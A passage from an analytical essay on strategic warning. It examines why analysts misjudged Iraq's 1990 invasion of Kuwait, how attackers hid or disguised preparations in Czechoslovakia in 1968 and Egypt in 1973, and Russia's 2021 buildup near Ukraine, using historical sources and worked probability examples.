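Meanwhile, Saddam was reassuring people. On 25 July he summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie, who told him, as American officials had several times before, that the United States took no position on his dispute with Kuwait. She later testified that he had promised "in very clear terms" not to invade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*. *The Plan to Invade Kuwait*, an extract from a US Marine Corps history, describes a narrower promise, which would expire within a week, that nothing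 would happen until Iraq and Kuwait had met for talks.

Others also offered reassurance. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) reports that Richard Haass, a White House adviser who had read Glaspie's reports, called the buildup a form of gunboat diplomacy that should pass peacefully. King Hussein of Jordan told President Bush that he hoped something would be worked out. As late as 31 July, the king and Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, were telling Washington that Saddam was blustering, according to the memoirs of Secretary of State James Baker, quoted in *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997).

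The ambassador, the king and the Egyptian president had all received assurances from Iraq, so an analyst should have counted their matching reports largely as one piece of evidence, even though all three seemed well placed to judge. It was also weak evidence, because a leader planning a surprise attack would give much the same assurances as one who was bluffing.

Kuwait's government put its forces on full alert on 17 July and partly stood them down nine days later. Fred Hart, an American officer advising the Kuwaiti army, visited its brigades in the last week of July and found them in their summer routine, with most of their leaders on leave. Hart recalls in *The Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait* that private citizens were more worried. They moved so much money abroad that the government stopped electronic transfers, and flights out of the country sold out.

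On 29 July, the head of Hart's office suggested sending the American women and children to Saudi Arabia. The ambassador in Kuwait refused, because he thought Iraq was bluffing and talks would settle the dispute. An observer could therefore infer what the ambassador believed from the families' presence, but very little about Iraq.

The talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, failed. Iraqi troops crossed the border in the early hours of 2 August and took Kuwait City that day.

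### The people who expected an attack

Charles Allen was the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a senior official who advised the director of central intelligence. On 25 July he issued a "warning of war" memorandum. According to a 2002 article by Richard Russell, quoted in SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen*, Allen wrote that Iraq was close to being able to occupy much of Kuwait and put the chance of some sort of military operation at better than 60 percent.

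This was a good warning, a week ahead, but "of some sort" was so vague that even an Iraqi landing on an empty island would have made it correct. Allen later told Mitzel that the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize the Kuwaiti part of the Rumaila field, so he was evidently worried about something bigger. He could not persuade the White House, which preferred the judgment of Arab leaders. His record was mixed. SourceWatch also quotes an article saying that in 1973 he had judged the Egyptian and Syrian exercises near Israel to be a bluff.

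Pat Lang, the DIA's senior officer for the Middle East, went further. On 27 July he and other DIA analysts told the Kuwaiti ambassador in Washington that Iraq was going to invade. According to Bob Woodward's *The Commanders*, Lang argued in an e-mail three days before the attack that the force was out of proportion to a bluff, so Saddam must intend to use it. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regarded this as a personal assessment based on no new information. Iraq still seemed to lack the munitions, communications and air power for an attack.

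Lang was right. The size of the force was strong evidence against a limited seizure, since Iraq could have taken two islands and an oilfield with a much smaller one. But it was weaker evidence against coercion, because a government that wants more than $24 billion and an island has reason to threaten its neighbour with total defeat.

The DIA was divided. While Lang was warning of an invasion, the agency was reporting in its published digests and assessments that Iraq was applying pressure and that Kuwait would probably give Saddam most of what he wanted. Kuwaiti officers expected Iraq to seize the northern oilfield and the islands of Warba and Bubiyan. Iraqi troops had seized a Kuwaiti border post in 1973, so a limited attack had some precedent. There was no obvious precedent for one Arab state conquering another, and many officials in Washington and the region considered it unthinkable.

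By the morning of 1 August, the intelligence services had changed their minds. The Friday Times' *Gulf War Log* (2022) reports that Powell read DIA and CIA assessments stating plainly that Iraq was about to invade. The DIA says that no American command or agency had ever gone to the highest alert level before a conflict began. But the warning left less than a day to act, and much of Kuwait's army was still on leave.

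### The missing artillery

In late July CENTCOM sent the Kuwaiti government satellite photographs to show that the Iraqi force was ready to strike. Hart recalls that, according to the intelligence, the force lacked only its artillery, which Iraq had not brought forward. According to *The Plan to Invade Kuwait*, the missing artillery raised some doubt among American analysts about what Iraq intended.

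Analysts had counted 198 Iraqi guns in the area on 22 July, but they had not seen artillery moving up to support an assault. Iraqi offensives late in the war with Iran had relied on heavy bombardment, and a February 1990 DIA study based its account of Iraqi doctrine on that war. It was reasonable to expect Iraq to fight that way again.

The Iraqi plan was different. Ra'ad Hamdani, whose memoirs Woods uses extensively, commanded the armoured brigade that led the invasion. The brigade had to drive about 160 km, from southern Iraq to the coast just south of Kuwait City, and get through a pass before a Kuwaiti brigade could block it. Hamdani thought success depended on surprise, which required speed. He also had no ill will towards the Kuwaitis and wanted to limit casualties, so he planned no preliminary shelling.

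*The Plan to Invade Kuwait* goes a little too far in saying that Iraq invaded without artillery support. Woods describes 130 mm guns following the assault columns and firing illumination shells ahead of them, and Hart heard artillery near his house by 5 a.m. The sign that analysts had found absent in July was preparation for a bombardment before the attack, and Hamdani did not need such a bombardment.

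Supplies were also a misleading indicator. The first tanks arrived without supply units, though the DIA learned of a supply site two days later and of a larger movement on 27 July. The attackers planned for their supply units to follow up to 24 hours behind. In the meantime, the armoured columns would use extra fuel and water carried on their vehicles, as well as Kuwaiti filling stations, water and hospitals. An analyst who waited for field hospitals and tanker trucks to gather on the Iraqi side could therefore have given warning too late.

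Air power was a poor indicator of whether Iraq intended coercion or invasion, because Iraqi aircraft could reach Kuwait from bases further north and did not need to gather near the border first. On the morning of the invasion, Hart watched Iraqi fighter-bombers attack Kuwait's international airport.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of checklist could affect an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks attack and coercion are equally likely, and that artillery would move forward in 30 percent of coercive buildups. If it would also move forward before 95 percent of attacks, its absence lowers the chance of attack from 50 percent to about 7 percent. But the 95 percent figure represents attacks on Iran. If Iraq would move artillery forward before only half of its attacks on an opponent as weak as Kuwait, the absence of artillery lowers the chance only to about 42 percent.

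Analysts should therefore check a list of indicators based on the enemy's usual methods against what the particular attack would require. The DIA had already done most of this for Kuwait. On 25 July it estimated that the Iraqi forces then in place could overwhelm the Kuwaiti army and occupy the whole country in five days. If that was right, Iraq did not need to bring up more guns, so their absence should not have reassured anyone.

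Two other indicators could fit either explanation. Iraq switched on its air defence radars on 29 July, which an Air Force chronology released by the Department of Defense (1996) calls "a sign of impending battle". But activating air defences is weak evidence on its own, and Iraq had feared an Israeli air raid since the spring. Iraqi aircraft photographed military objectives in Kuwait City on 11 July. Increased reconnaissance is on Grabo's list of highly specific indicators, but Saddam would have wanted those photographs even if he was only considering an invasion.

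### When Saddam decided

Woods cannot establish when Saddam decided to invade. Saddam made important decisions in small, closed meetings that often left no record. The surviving evidence shows the preparations more clearly than the decision:

- Early in the summer, Saddam asked the Republican Guard's chief of staff to look at the border, and then to write a detailed plan for taking Kuwait.
- On 15 July Hamdani received orders to move his brigade south. He told his officers that it was probably a show of force to put pressure on Kuwait.
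- On 20 July his division commander made him swear an oath of secrecy and told him that they were going to occupy the country. The plan was still only an outline.
- On 31 July commanders learned the date and hour of the attack.

Chardell describes two competing Iraqi plans. Plan A was to seize Warba, Bubiyan and a strip of Kuwait no more than 30 to 50 km deep, and Plan B was to seize the whole country. He writes that Plan A was the more likely choice until late July, when Saddam concluded that holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel. So people who expected a limited seizure may have been roughly right about Iraq's thinking for much of July.

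Chardell places the final decision just before midnight on 1 August, after Iraq's negotiators had returned from Jeddah. This is hard to take literally, because commanders had known the date of the attack since the previous day, and at around 11 p.m. American technicians running a radar balloon in Kuwait reported a column of armour several kilometres long heading south. The midnight meeting could have confirmed the attack or failed to stop it, but the army was already carrying out its orders.

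If Saddam had not yet decided whether to invade when the troops moved, no indicator in mid-July could have revealed his decision. Even a well-placed spy might have misled Washington. A spy on Hamdani's staff would have reported a show of force in good faith. The army's chief of staff later said that he had not known about the invasion in advance, and the navy's commander learned of it only about 36 hours beforehand. A spy who obtained the plan on 20 July would have had nearly the best evidence on Grabo's list, but Saddam could still have chosen the smaller operation or called off both.

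When a leader is undecided, analysts can still estimate what he will do if his demands are refused, and how likely a refusal is. The DIA came close to this in its assessment of 30 July, when it said that military action was likely if Kuwait stood firm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an Iraqi attack is 80 percent if Kuwait refuses Iraq's demands and 10 percent if Kuwait satisfies them. The overall chance of an attack is then 24 percent if Kuwait is 80 percent likely to satisfy the demands, and 66 percent if Kuwait is only 20 percent likely to satisfy them.

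On these figures, an analyst who understood Iraq perfectly could still have been badly wrong by misjudging Kuwait. This seems to have been part of the problem. In its digest of 27 July, the DIA expected Kuwait to give in on most points. Hart, who worked with Kuwaiti officers, writes that the Kuwaitis were determined not to give up territory or completely forgive the debt. American officials could have asked the Kuwaitis about this much more easily than they could have found out what Saddam was thinking.

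It is also possible that Saddam no longer wanted a settlement. Woods notes that at Jeddah Iraq added a demand for a further $10 billion loan guarantee, and Hart thinks the meeting was a ploy. In that case Kuwaiti concessions might not have helped, and the 10 percent in the example is too low.

### Mitzel's case for the speeches

Mitzel, a US Air Force officer, thought Saddam's public statements were enough to predict the invasion. From a small sample of speeches and Iraqi press reports, translated by the US government, he concluded that analysts should have judged an invasion nearly certain by 17 July.

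Mitzel's best evidence is a letter and a speech. In the letter, dated 16 July and addressed to the Arab League, Iraq compared Kuwait's oil policy to military aggression. In the speech the next day, Saddam said Iraqis would have to resort to "effective action" if words failed to protect them. Mitzel reads this as close to a declaration of war. He thinks officials dismissed it because they could not imagine one Arab state invading another.

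Chardell's research suggests that Saddam sincerely believed Kuwait was part of an American and Israeli plot against him, so it was a mistake to dismiss his accusations as insincere. The speeches deserved attention because they showed that Kuwait faced a serious threat, but "near certainty" is much too strong.

A government trying to extract money would have used the same language. Glaspie reported at the time that the letter and speech marked the start of an effort to get billions of dollars from the Gulf states, a sensible interpretation given Iraq's demands. Even the troop buildup was uncertain on 17 July, when the DIA had only unconfirmed reports of it. Mitzel cites 30,000 soldiers at the border to support his case, but the first reports of divisions moving there arrived two days later.

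He also chose his examples because wars followed, but Saddam did not carry out all his threats. The letter and the speech also attacked the United Arab Emirates, which Iraq did not invade. In April Saddam had threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and by early May talk of war between the two countries was widespread in the region. An analyst who treated Saddam's fiercest speeches as near-certain predictions would have focused on Israel that spring rather than Kuwait.

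Allen, who did warn of an attack, told Mitzel that he had relied mainly on images of the preparations and on the number and location of the troops. He said Saddam's speeches had not been a defining part of his analysis.

In 1961, Iraq's ruler claimed Kuwait, and Britain sent troops to defend it. Mitzel cites this as a case in which a government correctly took Iraq at its word. But Mobley's *Gauging the Iraqi Threat to Kuwait in the 1960s* shows that the evidence of an impending attack was thin. The British acted on reports that an Iraqi armoured regiment was heading south. Their reconnaissance aircraft, hampered by haze, failed to find the tanks, and by mid-August British intelligence still could not confirm that the regiment had moved. The British ambassador in Baghdad thought the Iraqi force had turned back. Britain may have either prevented an invasion or responded to a false alarm.

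### October 1994

Saddam sent Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait again in early October 1994. They included the Hammurabi Division, to which Hamdani's brigade had belonged in 1990. Iraq wanted the United Nations to lift the sanctions that had followed the invasion, and its officials had hinted at trouble if they stayed in place. American officials soon counted more than 60,000 Iraqi troops in the south.

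President Clinton ordered tens of thousands of troops and several hundred aircraft to the region without waiting to find out whether Iraq was bluffing. Soldiers flew to Kuwait to collect tanks that the United States had stored there. On 10 October Iraq announced that it was pulling its troops back. Five days later, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq complete the withdrawal and not send such a force south again. In November Iraq formally recognised Kuwait's independence and borders.

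Iraq had the same president as in 1990 and again combined threats with troop movements on the same border, using some of the same units. Mitzel's method would probably have predicted another invasion. An analyst comparing the two episodes could treat a Republican Guard deployment near Kuwait as alarming, but not as a reliable sign of attack rather than coercion.

Saddam's withdrawal in 1994 does not prove that he was only bluffing. He may have meant to put pressure on the United Nations, or he may have been waiting to see how Washington reacted. In July 1990 the United States had no ground combat force in Kuwait, and its ambassador had told him that it took no position on his dispute with Kuwait. By 1994 the United States had already driven his forces out of Kuwait once, and it was sending troops back.

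Washington could act on an uncertain warning in 1994 because it had equipment in place and Kuwait's permission to use it. In 1990 Kuwait had not asked for help, even after seeing the satellite photographs. Hart writes that the Kuwaiti government had called off its own alert for fear of provoking Saddam.

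## How attackers hide, disguise and fake the indicators

In July 1990, Iraq wanted Kuwait to see its troops, at least while it was still asking for money. But a government that wants surprise can handle a preparation that might reveal its plans in four ways: skip it, hide it, give it an innocent label, or stage false signs of calm or of an attack elsewhere.

### Four methods

An attacker leaves nothing to find only when it skips a preparation altogether. Iraq skipped the preliminary bombardment, so watching for one could not have helped. Skipping preparations leaves the attacker less ready. It can most easily drop those that insure against trouble, such as field hospitals, reserve units and spare bridges, and gamble on a short war. It can't drop anything that the first day of its plan depends on, such as boats and bridges for an army that has to cross a canal 200 metres wide.

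Hiding preparations for an attack slows them and makes them harder to coordinate. Trucks that move only at night deliver less, and officers who don't know the plan can't prepare for it. Hiding works best on things that are small, indoors or on paper. Grabo describes a Japanese navy war plan of 5 November 1941 that gave accurate details of the coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia but left out Pearl Harbor. The navy passed on that part only by word of mouth, so a stolen copy of the plan would not have revealed it.

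Grabo thinks that secrecy alone can rarely conceal a large mobilization. Moscow largely hid its deployments for closing the Berlin border in 1961, but it could not have hidden the force around Czechoslovakia in 1968. Her claim is probably right about tanks and trains but less convincing about people, since by her own account American intelligence missed the Soviet reservists called up that May.

An attacker can disguise preparations with almost no effort by admitting the activity and lying about its purpose, usually by announcing a cover exercise. This works for anything that real exercises also include, such as troop trains, busy headquarters and bridges at a training site. It should fail for preparations that exercises don't need. The announcement itself is very weak evidence either way, because a government would make it whether the exercise was real or not.

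A government planning an attack can also hint that it is bluffing to force concessions. This explains even expensive preparations, since a government that only wanted to coerce its opponent would make them too. An offer to keep talking may be enough to give this impression. Barton Whaley, whose study of military deception Grabo relies on, found this ruse before Japan's attacks on Port Arthur and Pearl Harbor, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

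A government gives up little when it fakes calm with announcements alone, and more when it sends real soldiers home. Faking calm works with indicators that the government can quickly reverse, such as leave, discharge dates and its leaders' travel plans. False signs of attack are meant to mislead the defender about where or when the attack will come. During the Korean War, the United States planned a fake landing at Kojo, and even the commanders of the naval bombardment thought it was real. In June 2025, some American B-2 bombers flew west over the Pacific as a decoy while seven others flew east to bomb Iran.

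A fake attack uses up fuel, ammunition and the time of real units. It is also a poor choice for a government that wants to look peaceful, because it puts the victim on guard, but it can still be very useful against a victim who already expects a fight. Among the surprises Whaley studied, the victim was wrong about the place in 72 percent of cases, the time in 66 percent and the attacker's strength in 57 percent.

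### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party and began to allow freer speech and real elections. Soviet leaders feared that the reforms would spread through the Warsaw Pact, their military alliance in Eastern Europe. Soviet divisions moved towards the Czechoslovak border in early May, and on 24 May the Pact announced an exercise.

That exercise was partly real. *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a later CIA history, lists it as a command post and communications exercise that ran from 20 to 30 June. But the CIA (1968) reported at the time that the Pact had planned it for the autumn and brought it forward because of the "situation" in Czechoslovakia. Although Prague had said that only "marker units", small detachments that stand in for larger ones, would take part, it disclosed on 23 June that a Soviet tank unit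 had taken up a position in the west of the country.

The Pact's command also declared the exercise over 11 days later than Czechoslovak officials did, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *PACT EXERCISES No Date For End Of Withdrawal*. The officials said 5,000 to 6,000 Soviet troops were still in the country on 23 July. The exercise plainly served as a pretext for bringing troops in, though Grabo's claim that Soviet forces held no real exercises all summer is a little too strong if staff exercises count.

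The CIA's *Military Developments in the Soviet-Czech Confrontation*, a memorandum dated 2 August 1968, describes the activity of May and June as mainly a show of force by units without the support needed for a long fight. That changed in July. On 23 July Moscow announced a large "rear services exercise" in the western Soviet Union. Under that name the army called up reservists and took trucks and drivers from the harvest. Freight cars began to gather in Poland at about the same time.

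On 30 July Moscow extended the "exercise" to Poland and East Germany. By then five armies stood near the Czechoslovak border, and the Pact had increased its air regiments there from 14 to 24.

The label was clever, because only a drill for supply troops would account for so many of them. But according to the CIA memorandum, the call-up was unprecedented for the Soviet Union in peacetime. The memorandum also explains that the army needed the call-up because Soviet divisions depended on supply and repair units that, outside East Germany, hardly existed until reservists filled them. Without those units, the divisions could not fight for more than a few days.

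A supply drill also did not explain why whole combat divisions were moving. Within three days of the first movements into Poland, tourists and other travellers had reported heavy Soviet traffic at the border crossings half a dozen times. According to Grabo, 11 or 12 Soviet divisions were in Poland in early August, compared with the usual two. Even the analysts most inclined to issue warnings would not have believed that figure at the time.

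Moscow announced the end of the rear services exercise on 10 August 1968. If it had only been an exercise, the drivers should then have gone back to the harvest, but the army kept them until the autumn. The Warsaw Pact announced a communications exercise the same day, according to *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, an in-house history in the US National Security Agency's Cryptologic Almanac. The scenario had Pact armies fighting their way into West Germany, which would have helped explain heavy radio traffic between headquarters. An air defence exercise ran from 11 to 20 August, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia began late on 20 August.

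Much American intelligence reporting had repeated the Soviet labels as if they were accurate descriptions. Grabo complains that some studies written after the invasion still did so, and even retold the exercise scenarios from the Soviet press. She blames rote repetition, but analysts probably also repeated the labels because they depended on Moscow for the news. The August memorandum admits that the CIA could not confirm the scale of the mobilization and had inferred it from Soviet announcements. Analysts therefore learned of the mobilization and received the false explanation for it together, and it was easy to keep both. Even the memorandum, which says that Soviet units had entered Czechoslovakia in June "under the guise" of an exercise, sometimes calls the July mobilization "the exercise".

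An American satellite photographed better evidence, but nobody recovered its film canister until after the invasion. According to the CIA history, the film showed airfields packed with aircraft, and Soviet vehicles marked with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. The crosses would have been very hard to explain as part of a supply drill.

The false exercise labels probably misled American analysts less than their mistaken view of Soviet politics did. The August memorandum correctly judged that the Soviet high command had completed enough preparations to intervene. Most American analysts still expected restraint, and talks between Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders at the beginning of August seemed to settle the dispute. An analyst could have dismissed every exercise announcement and still concluded that Moscow was only applying pressure, as it had done under false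 labels in June. Soviet leaders seem to have made their final decision to intervene only between 16 and 18 August, so that conclusion may have been correct for most of the summer.

### Egypt, 1973

Five years later Egypt also called its preparations an exercise, and hid them much more thoroughly. Israel had held the Sinai peninsula since 1967, and the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. Israel needed 48 hours' warning to mobilize its reservists, and had planned on getting it. Egypt therefore had to get five infantry divisions ready to cross the canal without giving that much notice.

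Egypt disguised its preparations for the 1973 attack as an annual exercise, which the government had announced far in advance. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, Gawrych's study for the US Army, says the manoeuvres were due to end on 7 October. Egypt attacked on 6 October, so an observer waiting to see whether the troops went home on time would have found out the day after the attack began.

Egypt needed bridges to cross the Suez Canal in October 1973. Gawrych lists ten heavy bridges for tanks, five light bridges, ten pontoon bridges for infantry, 35 ferries and 750 rubber boats. Abouseada (2000), an Egyptian brigadier general, writes in *The Crossing of the Suez Canal, October 6, 1973* that the plan placed key parts of the crossing equipment along the front in advance, and that the attacking troops gathered over four months under cover of defensive preparations. Other accounts describe special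 crates that disguised the loads, and pits near the canal where soldiers hid them at night.

Israel had probably seen some of this equipment before. A defence blog post, Corporal Frisk's *exercises and a lack of confidence building measures* (2016), says that the Egyptian force on the canal in the spring of 1973 already included bridging equipment. Bridging equipment that has already spent months near a canal without an attack is weak evidence that one is imminent.

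Egypt's most original piece of equipment, the water pump, was not on any standard list. Israel had piled up a high wall of sand on its side of the canal, and explosives and bulldozers needed five or six hours to cut a gap for vehicles. A young Egyptian officer suggested water pumps, which could do it in two. The army bought 450 from Britain and Germany and used water cannon in its training. Gawrych thinks the Israelis failed to grasp what they were for.

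Egyptian troops hid behind the rampart on the west bank of the Suez Canal. A unit would march up to it for training and then march away, leaving some of its men behind with orders to stay out of sight. An observer could have noticed this only by counting the soldiers as they arrived and again as they left.

Egypt aimed its false signs of calm at the indicators that involve people. On 4 October it announced the demobilization of 20,000 troops and made a show of giving soldiers leave for the pilgrimage to Mecca. Newspapers advertised sailing races in which the head of the navy would take part. Romania's defence minister was invited to Cairo for 8 October. On the morning of the attack, soldiers posed as fishermen along the canal.

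Egypt gave up very little by making gestures such as announcing that 20,000 reservists were leaving. According to Abouseada, more than 80,000 infantry crossed in the first six hours, and Egypt had many more troops behind them. It had also called up reservists at intervals so that most would be ready when the attack began. Cairo Radio had announced one call-up on 27 September, as though it were part of the exercise. Observers needed to know how many reservists were still in uniform, which they could not learn from the announcement about those leaving.

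Egypt also delayed telling its own officers. Gawrych gives this sequence:

| Who learned of the attack | When |
|---|---|
| War minister and chief of staff | 22 September |
| Commanders of the two field armies | 1 October |
| Division commanders | 3 October |
| Brigade commanders | 4 October |
| Battalion and company commanders | 5 October |
| Platoon commanders | Six hours before the attack |

A spy in an Egyptian battalion would have had nothing to report until the day before the 1973 attack. Such late notice would usually be a serious handicap for troops, but the Egyptian army had held annual exercises since 1968 and had trained to cross the Suez Canal. The same secrecy does more harm to an army without that practice, as it did to the Russian soldiers who were kept uninformed before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

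Syria hid much less than Egypt. By 26 September Israel knew that Syria had cancelled leave, activated reservists and mobilized civilian vehicles. But Israeli military intelligence believed that Syria would not fight alone and that Egypt was too busy with its internal affairs to join in. By feigning calm, Egypt therefore made Syria's preparations seem less dangerous too. Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, sent a tank battalion to the Syrian front as a precaution, but he took it from the Sinai, where Egypt was about to attack.

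The concealment was far from perfect. Israeli intelligence noticed more troops near the canal, and more military communications, than a normal exercise would explain. Neither Egypt nor Syria could stop the Soviet Union from flying out the families of its personnel. Gawrych warns that Egyptian accounts make the deception sound neater than it was, and attributes much of its success to Israeli overconfidence. Israel had also mobilized some reservists at great expense during a similar scare in May, and no attack had come. By October, Israel already believed an attack was unlikely, so Egypt only had to avoid giving it a strong reason to change its mind.

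### What secrecy costs in readiness

Suppressing a preparation usually leaves the attacking force less ready. The Soviet divisions around Czechoslovakia could have moved in July without calling up any truck drivers, which would have given the West less warning, but they could then have fought for only a few days. That might have been enough, since the Czechoslovak army did not resist, but Moscow could not count on this and had an occupation to supply afterwards. Grabo mentions signs that Soviet forces ran short of supplies even with the mobilization and without a battle.

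A hypothetical example shows when hiding preparations is worth the loss of strength. Suppose a fully prepared attacker has a strength of 100, and one that has skipped or hidden many preparations has a strength of 60. Suppose also, as in Slantchev's model, that the attacker's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength.

| Situation | Attacker | Defender | Attacker's chance |
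|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opponent, open preparation | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Equal opponent, secret preparation, quick result | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Equal opponent, secret preparation, long war | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| Weak opponent, open preparation | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Weak opponent, secret preparation | 60 | 5 | 92% |

Against an equal opponent, secrecy helps an attacker only if the attacker can win before the defender mobilizes. The long-war figure assumes that the attacker doesn't catch up in the meantime. An attacker facing a weak opponent loses almost nothing by skipping preparations, as Iraq did before invading Kuwait.

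A short raid is easy to conceal for a similar reason, because it ends before supplies run low. When Israel struck Egypt's airfields in June 1967, its deception was modest. The government said it would rely on diplomacy for the moment, gave several thousand soldiers weekend leave and described its cabinet meetings as routine. The aircraft attacked while most Egyptian officials were on their way to work. Grabo thinks the greatest surprise was how thoroughly the raid destroyed the Egyptian air force, and she blames Egypt's commanders for not dispersing or sheltering their planes. A raid can also be very small. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor with only 14 aircraft.

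Missile strikes may need even less visible preparation, since crews can often fire from their peacetime positions. Grabo accepts that a nuclear-armed state could in theory strike with almost none. She reports that few analysts expected this, because they thought that relations would visibly worsen first and that some military signs would appear. Their expectation is reasonable, but worsening relations are poor evidence of when a strike will come. Secrecy is also riskier for the attacker if the victim can hit back, because the attacker has to choose between protecting its own people and keeping the attack secret.

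Egypt in 1973 seems to be an exception, since it attacked a strong opponent in secret with a well-prepared force. It had started preparing long before, spending years on exercises, buying the pumps in 1971 and 1972, and letting its neighbours get used to large forces on the canal. It also aimed to take only a strip 10 to 15 km deep on the far bank, within range of its anti-aircraft missiles. An advance across the whole Sinai would have needed much more preparation, some of it harder to pass off as routine.

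### What analysts can do about it

Grabo writes that the best analysts may be as vulnerable to deception as beginners, and that studying past cases only strengthens this impression. Whaley found that deceivers almost always succeed, even against victims who are skilled at deception themselves, and that a few old tricks work again and again. These findings may overstate the success rate somewhat, because failed deceptions are less likely to be recorded. But analysts do get little practice at detecting serious deception. A government that lied constantly would soon lose its credibility, so most save serious deception for the rare occasions when they badly need it.

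She mainly advises analysts to expect deception whenever the stakes are high and large forces are deploying. She would be most suspicious of a government that becomes more conciliatory as its army grows. She also tells analysts to set aside reports of doubtful origin and build a base of facts from sources with no reason to mislead them, against which they can test other reports. Collectors therefore need to tell them where each report came from and how it arrived.

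Her rule to "keep your eyes on the hardware" would have helped in August 1968, when American concern faded while the Soviet force was still growing. It would have helped less in October 1973, because much of Egypt's hardware had been near the canal for months. It also does little to distinguish preparations for attack from coercion, as India's ten-month deployment on the Pakistani border showed.

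If analysts treat signs of war as evidence of an attack and signs of calm as evidence of deception, no evidence could ever count against an attack. Using the likelihood ratio, they can ignore an announcement of leave and still be reassured when troops actually go home. Suppose that analysts put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, and then the other government announces generous leave. If 40 percent of attackers and 30 percent of peaceful governments would announce this, the chance of attack rises only to about 13 percent. Now suppose that analysts ignore the announcement, but observers confirm that most of the army's tank crews and engineers have gone home. If that happens before 2 percent of attacks and in 40 percent of peaceful periods, the chance falls from 10 percent to about half a percent.

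Grabo argues that an adversary would hardly bother to deceive anyone unless it were planning something unpleasant. A detected lie is therefore a good reason to stop believing that a buildup is an exercise, but a weaker reason to expect an attack, since governments also lie about buildups meant only to frighten.

Exercise announcements are also easier to test than Grabo suggests, because they usually state who will take part, where and until when. In 1968 analysts could have checked the Soviet announcements against the tank unit that should not have been there, the troops who stayed after June and the trucks that didn't return to the harvest. In 1973 the announced end date didn't help, but comparing the exercise with those of earlier autumns could have. Israeli intelligence had already noticed that the exercise was unusually large, but its senior officers did not pursue the point.

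Grabo's last suggestion is that commanders prepare their forces even when they think an attack is unlikely. After June 1967 the Soviet Union began building individual shelters for its aircraft. Shelters protect aircraft even if no one has seen through the enemy's cover story, and they do not have to be mobilized again at every alarm.

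## Russia's buildup around Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

Twice before 2021, Russia had sent troops into a neighbouring country during or just after an exercise. In July 2008, about 8,000 Russian troops trained north of the Georgian border in an exercise called Kavkaz 2008. It officially ended on 2 August, but some units stayed near the border and entered Georgia when war broke out a few days later. Russian railway troops had also spent June and July repairing a line in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. The repairs had no apparent role in the exercise, and Russia then used the line to bring in forces.

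On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap inspection of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next morning, armed men without insignia took over the parliament of Crimea, a region of Ukraine. Most of the 150,000 troops stayed far from Crimea, but their movements gave Ukraine's government reason to worry about its eastern border instead.

Both operations were small enough to need few of the preparations analysts look for before an invasion. They also don't show how often large exercises lead to war. Russia held a very large exercise most autumns, including Kavkaz 2016 and Kavkaz 2020 in the same part of the country, and nearly all of these ended without a war.

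### Spring 2021

In March and April 2021, trains carried Russian tanks, heavy artillery and missile launchers towards Ukraine and into Crimea. Ukrainian officials expected the force to reach 120,000, while American officials counted about 80,000. These totals made the movement look bigger than it was because Russia already had almost 87,000 troops near the border, according to *The Russian and Ukrainian Spring 2021 War Scare*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. Even on the Ukrainian figures, Russia added only about 13,000 to 33,000 troops.

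Rob Lee (2021), in *Why Did the Kremlin Mass Its Forces Near Ukraine?*, considered whether the buildup was an exercise, preparation for an attack or coercion. He doubted that it was only an exercise because some of the units came from Siberia, Moscow had not briefed foreign military attachés as it usually did, and the military district next to Ukraine had hosted the army's main annual exercise just seven months earlier.

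Lee also thought an attack unlikely, partly because Russia made so little effort to hide. It could have covered the vehicles on the trains, moved them at night and kept Western reporters away from the camps. He also saw no objective that would justify an invasion, which would unite NATO, bring new sanctions and possibly lead Sweden or Finland to join the alliance. He was right about these consequences, but Russia invaded ten months later anyway. Openness was also a poor guide to Russia's intentions, since it did little to conceal its deployments over the whole year before the invasion, as The Intercept (2022) reported.

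American analysts had good reason to doubt an attack in spring 2021, because they saw too few of the spare parts, field hospitals and ammunition stocks that a large invasion would need. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Mobilization on Ukraine's Borders and in Occupied Crimea* also mentions analysts who noticed that supply units were limited. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators, followed the trains through an online wagon-tracking service. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that the group saw no sign yet of a direct invasion.

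Janes (2021), a defence intelligence company, identified a field hospital at the Pogonovo training ground, south of the city of Voronezh, and CSIS's *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine's Border* describes one there in satellite images of 10 April. One hospital beside two brigades is about what a big exercise might include. In March, makers of farm machinery complained that the army's trains were keeping them from supplying their customers. Grabo counts such disruption as a sign of mobilization, but no attack followed that spring.

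On 22 April, after more than 2,000 paratroopers had jumped in an exercise in Crimea, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu announced that the troops would be back at their bases by 1 May. President Biden had phoned Putin about a week earlier and proposed a summit. Two weeks after Shoigu's announcement, American officials said that only a few thousand troops had left. By June, Ukraine estimated that 12,000 had gone, which left about as many as before the buildup.

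The 41st Army, from Siberia, left heavy equipment at Pogonovo, supposedly for an exercise in September. This made the next buildup harder to time, because soldiers can travel much faster than tanks. Western governments had correctly dismissed the threat because the support units were missing. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) suggests the Kremlin learned from this that it could bring those units in late and be ready before anyone had time to send Ukraine much help. The study gives no citations, because much of its evidence is secret, and two of its authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. Whether or not Moscow reasoned this way, an indicator that appears only in the last few weeks before an attack gives little lead time.

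### The second buildup

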